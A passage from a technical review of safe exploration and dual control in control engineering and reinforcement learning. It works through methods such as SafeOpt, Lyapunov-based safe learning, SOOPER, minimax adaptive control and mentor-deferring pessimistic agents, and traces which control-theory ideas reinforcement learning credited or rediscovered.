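where γₜ measures how much t trials can reveal about f. With B = 0, γₜ = 1, ten trials and δ = 0.1, the bounds are 171 standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with 2 in the furnace example. With bounds that wide, one reading at setting 4 would certify nothing.

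Researchers have tried two ways around the problem. Fiedler (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, uses only a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise to guarantee safety. For the furnace, with noise of at most 1, the reading at setting 4 guarantees an output of at least 76 − 1 − 12 = 63 at the neighbouring settings. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates B from the data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. The paper also points out that Lipschitz constants are about as hard to estimate as B, so replacing B with a Lipschitz constant doesn't remove the difficulty.

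### From settings to moving systems

A moving machine must be able to recover after each action. For this, *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a concept from control theory, the *region of attraction* of a policy, which is a set of states that the system never leaves under the policy and from which it eventually reaches the target.

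To find such a region, Berkenkamp and colleagues use a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the function decreases at every step from every state where its value is below some threshold, those states form a region of attraction. The dynamics are not known exactly, so the method requires the function to decrease even in the worst case that is plausible under a Gaussian process model.

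Suppose an engineer's model predicts that a policy halves the deviation x at each step, with an error of at most 0.1x². The next deviation is then at most 0.5|x| + 0.1x², which is smaller than |x| as long as |x| is below 5. A safe exploration algorithm can certify this range and experiment within it. If the data reduce the possible error to 0.05x², the certified range extends to |x| below 10. The algorithm alternates between choosing the policy with the largest certified region and taking informative measurements inside that region. In a simulation, it improved a neural-network controller for a pendulum without the pendulum ever falling.

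The guarantee assumes that the dynamics have no random noise, that their Lipschitz constants are known, and that the model's error bounds hold. It also requires an initial policy that stabilises the system near the target. In the running example, the controller hardly knows the sign of the gain, and any fixed feedback law that stabilises the system for a positive gain destabilises it for a negative one, so the method could not start. Wendl and colleagues add that the method relies on manually resetting the system at every time step, which is rarely possible in a factory or an aircraft.

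### Deferring to a mentor

All these methods need a designer who can specify what is unsafe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies how an agent could avoid disasters that nobody has specified.

A pessimistic agent can keep a list of possible models of the world and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case value among them. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar plan is worth 0.6 in all of them, while a new plan is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 0 in the third. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first model and adopts the new plan. With β = 0.95, it also considers the second and keeps to the familiar plan.

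Such an agent would rarely learn about new plans by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a trusted policy, that can act in its place. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts.

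In the example with β = 0.95, suppose the agent draws the first model of the world and a mentor who would use the new plan. The mentor's value is 0.9 and the agent's is 0.6. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 15 per cent. When it defers, it sees the result of the mentor's action. If the new plan goes well, the models that predicted otherwise lose probability, and the agent can later adopt the plan itself.

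Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also outperform its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, the agent learns to choose the better option more than half the time.

Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and that a computer could detect within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event, without the mentor having caused it first, is at most

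(1 − β) / (c·w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the relative probability of a "doom" model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two models, so the doom model keeps its relative probability. If β is high enough for the agent to consider the doom model, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers.

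The required β can be very close to 1. If w and c are both 0.01, reducing the bound to 1 per cent requires a β of 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor take every action at first, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent acts alone.

The theorem fails if the true model is not on the agent's list. It also does not protect against a disaster the mentor causes, and the full calculation is intractable for any rich set of models. Unprecedented events can be beneficial, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave those to its mentor too.

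### Where safe exploration stops

The furnace example ended with some safe settings still uncertified. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) examines how far safe exploration can go in general. The paper's model gives each state and action a set of possible next states, which must include the true one. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs that satisfy the constraints and within which the system can always stay, whichever possible next state occurs.

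Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between computing the largest feasible zone that the current model allows and collecting data throughout that zone. It uses the data to eliminate possible next states from the model, both inside the zone and, through a Lipschitz constant, outside it. They prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. With finitely many states and actions, the algorithm therefore reaches an *equilibrium*, where the zone is the largest the model allows and the model is the most precise that data from the zone allow.

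They also prove that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it reduce uncertainty about what lies outside. Safe exploration therefore can't get beyond its starting zone without some assumption of continuity.

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated systems and recorded no constraint violations. The first was a double integrator, in which the input changes a velocity, the velocity changes a position, and all values are whole numbers. The algorithm had an exact model of the dynamics in a small region around the target. For the pendulum, the researchers could not tell how much of the shortfall came from the equilibrium and how much from an approximation in the algorithm.

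| System | Setting | Rounds | Share of the true maximum zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Exact Lipschitz constant, 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | Constant of 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | Constant of 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator | Exact constant, smaller known region | 2 | 0.44% |
| Pendulum | Constant of 3 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | Constant of 4 | 1 | 8.55% |
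| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | Constant of 3 | 10 | 95.78% |

Overestimating the constant by 10 per cent only slowed exploration of the double integrator, but a 16 per cent overestimate stopped exploration almost at once. The coarse integer grid may make this drop sharper than it would be in a continuous system.

Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate and lowering it until exploration gives a reasonable result, but never below the true value. Data from the zone can't always show when the estimate has fallen below that value. For example, neighbouring furnace outputs differ by at most 5 between settings 3 and 9, but by 9 between settings 1 and 2.

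The guarantee still holds when the true dynamics lie outside the model, as long as the model's worst case is at least as bad as what really happens. The method is limited in practice because it assumes that each experiment can start from any chosen state and because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs.

### Exhausted safe sets and turn-off

An exhausted safe set resembles turn-off, which Yang and colleagues do not discuss. In both cases, uncertainty restricts the controller's actions, and the actions it still takes do not reduce that uncertainty. An overestimated Lipschitz constant has much the same effect as a large variance in the cautious law.

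Turn-off, however, comes from looking only one step ahead. Even a planner with an unlimited horizon would stop at the edge of an exhausted safe set, because no permitted experiment gives information about what lies beyond it. Adding a probing signal fixes turn-off but does not help when the safe set is exhausted.

Turn-off in dual control tends to end once noise has pushed the state far from its target. In safe exploration, however, the feasible zone already allows for every disturbance in the model, so the system stays inside it and learns nothing new. Expanding the zone requires outside information, such as a better Lipschitz constant or a mentor's experience.

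How soon a safe set stops growing depends on the model. In the running example, an input of 0.25 reduces the uncertainty about the gain, which makes the effects of all larger inputs more predictable. If the state and the estimate stay the same, the permitted input grows by about a quarter after the first step. The integrator has one gain that applies everywhere, whereas testing one furnace setting gives little information about distant ones.

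Safe sets compare less well with cautious control when the system drifts. A cautious controller acts less when a gain drifts, but SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, because it assumes that f is constant. If the furnace's output fell by half a unit a week at every setting, settings 3 and 9 would drop below the limit after 22 weeks, and SafeOpt would still list them as safe.

### Falling back on a conservative policy

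Wendl and colleagues start from a *prior policy* that is safe but performs poorly, rather than from a set of safe states. This policy can be trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and the training must allow for the worst plausible error in either. It has the same role as the stabilising controller that regret analyses of linear-quadratic control assume is available.

The SOOPER algorithm learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to estimate the cost of taking the learner's intended action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it includes a penalty for model uncertainty. The learner may take the action only if the cost so far plus this estimate is below the budget. Otherwise the prior policy takes over.

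With a budget of 10 and no discounting, a learner that has used 4 may go ahead if the pessimistic estimate of further use is 5. If it has used 6 and the estimate is still 5, the prior policy acts instead. The learner can therefore try actions that the prior policy would avoid, as long as the prior policy could still finish the episode within the budget.

SOOPER improves its policy inside the learned model, where an unsafe attempt does no harm. Each simulated run ends when the prior policy would take over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned. The learner therefore benefits from avoiding the takeover only if it can do better safely. An exploration bonus for model uncertainty also encourages it to collect data that will allow more policies to be proven safe.

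Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy meets the constraint. They also prove that total regret over N episodes grows more slowly than N. Many earlier methods expanded the safe set before pursuing reward, so their guarantees covered only the final policy and allowed poor performance until then.

In simulation, several algorithms continued learning on five tasks from prior policies trained on dynamics that differed from those of the test. Only SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five, and it performed at least as well as the others wherever they also stayed within it. It also worked with camera images as input, and with a prior policy trained on 2 million recorded transitions.

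The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller made 60 decisions per second, with delays in both steering and measurement. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, training on the real car roughly doubled the reward while the average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

The proof depends on the prior policy and on the model's error bounds. If the real car slides more than any plausible model predicts, the estimate of future cost will be too low, and the prior policy may take over too late or break the budget itself. The practical version measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, but networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. Wendl and colleagues found these uncertainty estimates reliable in their tests.

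The constraint limits only expected cost, so it permits an occasional crash. Wendl and colleagues leave open two harder problems, enforcing strict limits on particular states and learning from a single continuing run without resets.

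## Probing under safety constraints

Safe-set algorithms determine which experiments a learner may run, and the probing term in dual control estimates how useful an experiment would be. Several methods from control engineering combine the two. In these methods, the controller keeps a set of models that fit the data and chooses only inputs that are safe under all of them. Among those inputs, it favors ones that will shrink the set.

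### One probe, step by step

A modified version of the integrator with unknown gain shows how this works. The controller now knows that the gain b lies between 0.5 and 4 and that the noise never exceeds 0.5 in size. The state is 1 and must stay between −5 and 5.

1. The controller finds a feedback law that works for every gain in the interval. Under u = −0.44x, any deviation shrinks by at least 22 per cent per step, before noise. From any state within the limits, the next state is at most 4.4 in size.
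2. It plans a probe. An input of −1.375 is the largest that keeps the state within the limits for every gain and every noise value. At worst the state reaches −5, and the feedback law can recover from there.
3. It applies the probe and discards the gains that cannot explain the result. If the true gain is 2 and the noise is 0.2, the state moves by −2.55. Noise accounts for at most 0.5 of this, so b must lie between 1.49 and 2.22.
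4. It redesigns the law for the smaller interval. Under u = −0.54x, deviations shrink by at least 80 per cent per step.

| Input at x = 1 | Gains that still fit the data | Next state | Largest deviation that the noise can sustain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 to 4 | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| Feedback law, −0.44 | 0.5 to 2.68 | 0.31 | 1.59 |
| Probe, −1.375 | 1.49 to 2.22 | −1.55 | 0.62 |

The probe makes the next state worse but makes every later state easier to control. The guarantee depends on the noise bound being correct. If the noise were 0.9, the controller would compute that b lies between 0.98 and 1.71, a range that excludes the true gain.

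Step 1 also fails if the sign of the gain is unknown, as the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues does.

### Uncertainty in the parameters that matter

With several unknown parameters, the controller has to decide which ones to learn. Suppose a system x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) has estimates a = 0.9, accurate to within 0.01, and b = 1, accurate to within 0.3. Under the law u = −0.1x, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.8, with an error of at most 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.04, so the system is stable for all a and b within these bounds. If the designer recorded only the largest error, 0.3, and applied it to both parameters, the factor could be as high as 1.13. The designer could not certify the law and might run an experiment to learn a parameter that is already accurate enough.

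Many earlier designs for linear systems summarised model error in one or two numbers. In *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, Umenberger and Schön (2019) kept the whole matrix that records how much the data reveal about each combination of parameters. They started from the finding by Mania and colleagues that certainty-equivalent control is nearly optimal when model errors are small. When the errors are larger, it may not even stabilise the real system. Umenberger and Schön's controller therefore minimises the cost for the best-estimate model while stabilising every model in a confidence set. Earlier robust designs minimised the worst-case cost, which can make them conservative.

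The method divides the run into two periods, each with its own controller. The first controller regulates the system and collects data, which the designer uses to compute the second. To choose the first controller well, the designer has to predict how useful its data will be. As with the integrator, the gain in information is predictable but the new estimates are not, so Umenberger and Schön keep the estimates fixed in the plan and predict only how the information matrix will grow. They approximate this growth with a linear function that never exceeds it. This turns the joint choice of both controllers into a convex optimisation problem, in which a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. One remaining parameter needs a separate search.

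They tested the method on a system with two states and two inputs over 100 steps, starting from ten short runs with random inputs. They compared three controllers over 1,000 repetitions:

- a robust controller that did not explore on purpose
- the same controller with random noise added to its inputs
- the dual controller

The dual controller had the lowest total cost. Umenberger and Schön write that they tuned the random noise to give the same exploration cost as the dual controller, and that random exploration led to slightly better control afterwards but a higher total cost. These statements conflict, because an equal exploration cost and a lower cost afterwards would give random exploration the lower total. The exploration costs were probably matched only approximately. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some exploration lowers total cost than that targeted exploration outperforms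 random exploration.

The designer also has to set the length of the first period in advance. With several rounds of exploration, the designer would have to search over several extra parameters instead of one.

### A guarantee before the experiment

If the design holds the estimates fixed when planning, it cannot guarantee in advance how well the second controller will perform. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) addresses this with two changes.

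The exploration input is a sum of sine waves at chosen frequencies instead of feedback plus random noise. Because the input is fixed beforehand, the designer can calculate a lower limit on the information it will produce, allowing for noise and for every model in the initial set.

The second is a controller that takes the new estimates as inputs, a technique engineers call *gain scheduling*. The designer computes its coefficients before the experiment and checks them against every estimate the experiment might produce. After the experiment, the engineer inserts the new estimates to get the final feedback law without another optimisation. If δ is the error probability chosen for each of the three bounds involved, the controller meets its performance target with probability at least 1 − 3δ, or 97 per cent when δ = 0.01.

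The test system is a chain of four states that researchers regard as hard to learn. The input acts only on the last state, and each state passes 49 per cent of its value to the one before it. A single input of 1 shrinks to 0.06 by the time it reaches the first state four steps later, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A constant input builds up along the chain and reaches the first state at 85 per cent of its size, but an input that changes sign at every step arrives at about 1 per cent. Random inputs spread their energy over all frequencies, so much of it never reaches the first state.

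With the same energy, random inputs produced only about a tenth as much information about the first state as the designed sine waves did. The designed inputs reached the required level in all 50 trials and usually exceeded it, because the calculation allows for the worst case.

The benefit for control was smaller. The performance measure is the typical size of the state relative to the noise, so lower is better:

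| Controller | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|
| Robust controller without exploration | 3.05 |
| Best guarantee with exploration, at any input energy | 2.85 |
| Controller that knows the system exactly | 2.65 |

Exploration therefore closed half of the gap. Part of the rest comes from the conservative way in which the design checks stability.

The method assumes that the system is stable without control, because nothing corrects the state while the sine waves run. If this is in doubt, the designer can add a stabilising feedback law. The bounds on the estimates hold exactly only for an infinitely long experiment, but the example used 100 steps. This method and Umenberger and Schön's guarantee stability or average performance, but neither keeps the state within fixed limits such as −5 and 5.

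### Exploring only when a backup exists

Fixed limits are central to Dual-gatekeeper, the algorithm in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026). It applies to nonlinear machines with unknown constants such as drag or friction, and it plans again every few moments. Each round has these steps:

1. Plan a path for the mission, using the midpoint of each parameter's possible range.
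2. Plan several informative paths of different lengths. Each one trades mission cost against information about the parameters.
3. Pair each informative path with a backup that continues the mission without exploring, and reject the pair unless both are safe.
4. Reject any pair whose informative path would take the total extra cost of exploration over a budget. The extra cost is the predicted cost of the informative path minus that of the backup, or zero if the informative path is cheaper.
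5. Among the remaining paths, follow the one with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, with a discount for longer paths. If none remains, follow a backup.
6. Discard the parameter values that cannot explain the new measurements, and start again.

The algorithm assumes that the parameters are constant and enter the equations linearly, and that the controller measures the full state and knows a bound on the disturbances. The safety proof also assumes that a feasible backup exists at every round. The budget limits only the predicted cost, since the actual cost depends on the unknown parameters.

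The algorithm's developers at the University of Michigan tested two versions in simulation. In the first, a quadrotor with an unknown drag coefficient had to fly past obstacles. For each planned path, the algorithm calculated a tube that would contain the real path for every possible drag value and disturbance, and it required the whole tube to be safe. The tube around an informative path also had to end inside the tube around the backup path, so that the quadrotor could always switch back.

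The second version drove a racing car with unknown tyre friction. The developers had no backup that was safe by construction, so the algorithm simulated each candidate 1,000 times with random friction values and disturbances. It accepted the candidate if the simulations showed with high confidence that the failure probability was at most 5 per cent.

| Time to finish, in seconds | Quadrotor, course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Racing lap |
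|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe for the initial range, no learning | 18.68 | 16.00 | 15.94 | 244.85 |
| Passive learning | 10.78 | 11.76 | 11.70 | 77.10 |
| Fixed weight on information | 13.98 | 11.96 | 11.92 | 77.90 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 9.96 | 11.64 | 11.54 | 76.40 |

Most of the improvement came from passive learning, which alone removed at least 98 per cent of the uncertainty on every course, because a moving quadrotor or car constantly produces data about drag or friction. Deliberate exploration saved another 8 per cent of the time on the first quadrotor course and about 1 per cent elsewhere. On that first course the algorithm used almost none of its exploration budget, so the informative paths it chose were rarely worse than the backups on the planning objective.

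The comparison with a controller that puts a fixed weight on information is clearer. On the racing track, the fixed-weight controller was slower at every weight tested and explored for 71 to 76 seconds of each lap, compared with 10.5 seconds for Dual-gatekeeper.

### What a 5 per cent tolerance allows

The developers also tested the racing version on a slippery track with three tolerances. At 1 per cent, the car stayed within its limits throughout the eight-second test. At 5 and 10 per cent, it exceeded the limit on tyre force. The path it chose at 5 per cent had failed in 22 of 1,000 simulated runs.

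The likely reason is that the simulated runs drew friction values evenly from 0.45 to 0.58, the range that still fitted the data, while the true friction was 0.45. Failures are presumably most common at low friction, so averaging over the range understates the risk at the true value. Moldovan and Abbeel's door raised the same difficulty, since a fixed unknown does not average out.

The tolerance also applies to each planning round separately. If every round had the full 5 per cent risk of a violation and the risks were independent, a violation would be more likely than not within 14 rounds. A stricter tolerance requires many more simulations. Allowing for up to 64 tests per round, 1,000 runs without a failure can certify a failure probability no lower than 0.7 per cent. Certifying 0.1 per cent would take more than 7,000 such runs for each candidate.

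### An adversary instead of probabilities

Minimax adaptive control uses no probabilities at all. In the formulation by Kjellqvist and Rantzer (2024), in *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control*, an imagined adversary picks the true model from a finite list and also chooses every disturbance w. The controller tries to minimise, and the adversary to maximise, the sum of

x² + u² − γ²·w²

over all steps. The last term charges the adversary for large disturbances. If the controller can keep this sum bounded, the total of x² + u² is at most γ² times the total of w², apart from a constant that depends on the starting state. A small γ is therefore a strong guarantee. It also covers slightly wrong models, because the controller can treat small modelling errors as disturbances.

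The controller keeps a score for each model by computing the sum above with the disturbances the model would need to explain the data. Suppose an integrator's gain is either 1 or −1, the state is 1 and the controller applies −0.5. If the next state is 0.6, a gain of 1 needs a disturbance of 0.1, and a gain of −1 needs a disturbance of −0.9. With γ = 3, the penalties for these disturbances are 0.09 and 7.29, so the gain of 1 now has the higher score. With an input of zero, both models would need the same disturbance and their scores would stay equal.

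These scores replace a belief, with only one score per model. The exact optimal controller is still hard to compute, so Kjellqvist and Rantzer instead apply the feedback law designed for the model with the highest score. They then check a set of matrix inequalities that prove a bound on γ. This method works when the sign is unknown, where a single fixed law fails, because a wrong guess pushes the state away from the target, and that movement corrects the scores.

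Delays make the proof harder. In one example, the controller can see the effect of the unknown sign one step after acting, and the inequalities hold with γ = 6. In another, the effect appears only after two steps. Kjellqvist and Rantzer found no solution until they made the controller keep each law for two steps, which gave γ = 11.2. Their approximation of future costs does not capture the value of probing, so the controller waits for information instead of planning to obtain it.

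Kjellqvist and Rantzer's hardest example has two candidate systems whose outputs rise at nearly the same rate at first under a constant input. One output keeps rising, while the other turns back and crosses zero after about 100 steps. The minimax controller stabilised both systems with a guaranteed γ of 20. In a simulation of the second system, an ordinary self-tuning controller let a slow deviation build up and produced a large spike at step 355, which the minimax controller avoided. The gain measured in that simulation stayed below 0.9, so the guarantee was very loose. Kjellqvist and Rantzer note that including one awkward model in the list of candidates weakens the guarantee even when the real system is well behaved. They leave open how to choose a finite list that represents a continuous range of models.

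### When the unknown is another driver

In the examples so far, the unknown is a physical constant. A self-driving car merging into a lane, however, has to predict another driver, whose attention and intentions it cannot measure. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, treat these as the unknowns in a dual control problem.

In their highway example, the human driver is somewhere between focused and distracted, and prefers either the left or the right lane. Only a focused driver makes room for a merging car. The robot's hyperstate consists of the positions and speeds of both cars and a probability distribution over the driver's attention and preferred lane. A constraint forbids any state in a failure set, such as a collision.

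The robot's movements determine what it can learn about the driver. Suppose a focused driver makes room with probability 0.9 when the robot edges towards the lane, a distracted driver does so with probability 0.2, and the two types are equally likely. If the driver makes room, the probability that they are focused rises from 50 to 82 per cent. If they don't, it falls to 11 per cent. If the robot stays where it is, both types drive straight on, so the robot learns nothing about which type it is facing.

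In an exact solution, the number of hyperstates grows as usual, and human reactions make the belief non-Gaussian after a single step. Hu and Fisac therefore approximate the driver's response by a Gaussian around the most rational action and use the split horizon of Arcari and colleagues. In their illustrated example, the observation tree covers two steps and the rest of the plan covers four. Their controller is implicit, so the designer does not have to set a weight on information. In one of their simulated driving cases, the planners without a dual effect collided.

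The constraint covers collisions, but edging towards another car may alarm its driver. A designer who cares about that has to include it in the cost function. The method also relies on a model of how people react. If a driver behaves unlike any type in the model, the robot could misjudge both the risk of a probe and its result.

### Gains over safe sets, and computation

Like the methods in this section, safe-set algorithms such as SafeOpt take measurements where uncertainty is large. The methods here also plan how the data will improve later control, or at least check how much collecting it will degrade performance. They describe the system with a few constants that apply everywhere, like the integrator's gain, so exploration is much less likely to stop at the edge of the safe set. In the integrator example, a single probe raises the largest safe input at x = 0 from 1.1 to 2.0. However,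 these methods rely more heavily on the model having the right form. If the drag law had the wrong form, every certificate would be unreliable, however much data the controller collected.

Planning the experiment and the later controller together also takes more computation. The designs for linear systems do most of it in advance. The sine-wave design took about 28 seconds on an ordinary computer for its four-state example, and its computing time grows polynomially with the number of states and inputs. In minimax adaptive control, the number of inequalities grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidate models. The planners for robots and cars must compute while the machine is moving. In the racing example, Dual-gatekeeper may need up to 64,000 simulated runs per planning round, which a graphics processor can carry out in parallel.

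| Work | Largest test | What the controller did not know | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umenberger and Schön | 2 states, 2 inputs | 8 coefficients | Stability with 90 per cent probability |
| *Sequential learning and control* | 4 states, 1 input | 20 coefficients | Average performance with 97 per cent probability |
| Kjellqvist and Rantzer | 2 states, 1 input | Which of 2 models is true | Bounded effect of disturbances |
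| Hu and Fisac | Two cars on a highway | Driver's attention and preferred lane | No entry into a failure set |
| *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* | 7 states | 1 friction coefficient | At most 5 per cent failures per round |

All of these tests were simulations, whereas Wendl and colleagues ran their SOOPER algorithm on a real race car.

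## Which ideas reinforcement learning credited, rederived or left out

Reinforcement learning researchers have long known Feldbaum's name for the problem. Far fewer have used the methods that control engineers developed to solve it.

### What the textbook and the early papers credit

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, name Feldbaum in the historical notes to their chapter on *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. They write that control engineers know the conflict between exploration and exploitation as the conflict between identification and control, which Feldbaum called the dual control problem. Their bibliography has no entry under Bar-Shalom.

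Sutton and Barto credit Richard Bellman with the calculation that finds the best balance between exploration and exploitation. In 1956 he showed how dynamic programming could do this for a Bayesian learner. The attribution is fair, since Bellman published four years before Feldbaum and the trade-off itself goes back at least to William Thompson's work of 1933. Feldbaum extended the problem to systems that the learner's actions change. Besides losing reward, as in a bandit problem, a poor input to a machine leaves it in a worse position for the next step.

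Sutton and Barto describe the exact calculation mainly to explain why they don't pursue it. With two actions, two possible rewards and 1,000 steps, the tree of possibilities has 2²⁰⁰⁰ leaves, a 603-digit number. This count overstates the difficulty, because histories with the same successes and failures for each action lead to the same belief. Merging them leaves about 42 billion hyperstates, which a large computer could handle. But a third action raises the figure to about 1.4 quadrillion, so they are right that exact calculation is impractical for much larger problems. They also object that a Bayesian learner needs a prior, which they assume is usually unavailable.

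Sutton and Barto write that reinforcement learning was the first field to deal seriously with the computational problems of learning from interaction to achieve long-term goals. This claim is harder to defend, because Bar-Shalom and Tse had worked on those problems in the 1970s. Riordon's 1967 doctoral thesis on adaptive control had already combined dual control with Markov decision problems, the setting that reinforcement learning later adopted.

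Sutton and Barto date the full integration of dynamic programming with online learning to Chris Watkins's 1989 work. Their date is right if "learning" means learning the values of actions. An exact dual controller uses values that dynamic programming computed before the run, and only its belief changes as it acts. In Watkins's Q-learning, experience changes the values themselves, and the learner needs no model.

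Dayan and Sejnowski's *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* (1996) derived exploration bonuses from an approximation that it traced to a form of dual control. Richard Sutton's Dyna system had already used such bonuses in 1990 to make an agent retry actions it had neglected. Dayan and Sejnowski made them more systematic by adding a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty and a rule for turning that uncertainty into exploration. They compared their approach with Dyna in mazes whose barriers could move.

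A simple model of a maze with a movable barrier shows how an exploration bonus can follow from uncertainty. If the barrier has a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step, the chance that it has moved since the agent last looked is 39 per cent after 50 steps and 63 per cent after 100. The agent's reason to check therefore grows with time, without the designer having to choose a formula for the growth. So dual control provides part of the justification for exploration bonuses, which Klenske and Hennig later tested against it.

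In the same year, Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* proposed a substitute for Bayes-optimal learning that takes less computation. It treats each local decision in a Markov decision process as a bandit problem. In many bandit problems, the learner can compute a score for each option, the *Gittins index*, from that option's record alone, and choosing the option with the highest score is optimal. The approximation makes the calculation manageable because the learner doesn't have to plan over every combination of records.

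Klenske and Hennig cite Duff's 2002 thesis and a 2011 paper by Hennig as evidence that specialists in Bayesian reinforcement learning knew Tse and Bar-Shalom's work. They had some reason to stress how little attention that work got, since they were reviving the method, but Sutton and Barto's bibliography supports their judgement.

### What researchers on safe exploration cite

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, during learning or deployment. Feldbaum's problem fits this definition, because his total risk counts every loss the controller incurs while it learns.

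Researchers on safe exploration have borrowed much from control theory, but largely from branches other than dual control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which made safe exploration a standard problem in the field, compares exploration within a recoverable region to H-infinity control, which designs for the worst case. Its section on safe exploration does not mention dual control. Wendl and colleagues review Lyapunov methods, model predictive control and *safety filters*, which check each proposed input and replace it if it might lead to a violation. They mention neither Feldbaum nor dual control in their introduction or their review of related work.

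Their algorithm, SOOPER, still has a structure that Bar-Shalom and Tse would have recognised. The model's uncertainty enters twice, as a penalty when the algorithm estimates future harm and as a bonus when it plans where to explore, much like the caution and probing terms. The two methods differ in how they set the weights. In SOOPER, the weight on the penalty comes from the safety proof:

C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d) · β / σ

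Here C bounds the cost of a step (or the model's kernel, if that is larger), γ is the discount factor, d is the number of state variables, β is the width of the confidence bounds and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, d = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is about 5,900. It is this large because it must cover the worst plausible model over the whole horizon. The weight on Bar-Shalom and Tse's probing term instead measures how much later decisions depend on the unknown quantity.

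Other recent work does start from dual control. *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* credits Feldbaum with showing that an optimal decision may give up immediate performance for information that improves later decisions. It also notes that dual control, unlike ordinary exploration in reinforcement learning, explicitly values exploration by its effect on future uncertainty and performance. Its own method does not calculate that value, but follows a fixed schedule in which some trials aim at performance and others at information. The paper suggests that information trials could instead begin when performance stagnates or the simulated twin's errors grow.

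*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* uses dual control as its framework and identifies two weaknesses in existing approaches. Most add a weighted information term without accounting for when exploration would help the mission, and existing approaches generally lack safety constraints.

These papers are too few to show how common such credit is, but it seems to come from researchers who work with physical machines or processes. Banker and colleagues, who also point to dual control, are chemical engineers. *Reinforcement Twinning* comes mainly from fluid dynamicists, and *Trajectory Planning* from a robotics department.

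### A method invented twice

The clearest documented rediscovery took place inside control engineering. In *Dual iterative linear quadratic Gaussian control for uncertain nonlinear systems*, Mathis (2024) started from a method that Weiwei Li and Emanuel Todorov published in 2006. Their method plans a path for a nonlinear system, approximates the dynamics and cost near that path, improves the inputs and repeats. Mathis made it dual by adding the unknown parameters to the state, as Feldbaum's scheme requires.

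In January 2023, after writing the second draft of his thesis, Mathis found a reference to Bar-Shalom and Tse's papers from the 1970s and realised that they overlapped with his work. He had searched the literature on dual control as well as his own field, but the algorithm he was extending dated from the 2000s, and it had not occurred to him that someone might have built a dual version decades earlier.

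He found the same pattern in earlier work. In 1966 David Mayne published the method from which the Li–Todorov method descends, and Bar-Shalom and Tse do not appear to have known of it when they developed their own. Todorov does not appear to have known of Bar-Shalom and Tse's work either. Yet the old papers were not hard to find by searching for the idea instead of the algorithm. A patent agent whom Mathis's university hired in 2023 identified Bar-Shalom and Tse's papers as the one set of similar works.

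Mathis's version extends Bar-Shalom and Tse's, which assumed noise of a fixed size, to noise that grows with the state or the input, such as sensor errors that increase with distance. He also applied it to a model of an anaerobic digester with seventeen uncertain parameters and a model of COVID-19 with sixteen.

The two literatures classify the earlier method differently. Mathis calls it explicit because its cost function contains separate terms for uncertainty, but it is implicit by the usual definition in control engineering.

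### Eight ideas and what became of them

| Idea | Early statement in control | Counterpart in learning | Work in learning that credits it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-state planning | Feldbaum, 1960 | Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process | Duff's thesis, according to Klenske and Hennig | Credited; Bellman had solved the bandit case |
| Exploration trade-off | Feldbaum, 1960 | Exploration and exploitation | Sutton and Barto | Credited; older than dual control |
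| Caution from parameter variance | Dreyfus, 1964 | Expected cost under a learned model, as in PILCO | Klenske and Hennig | Credited by specialists |
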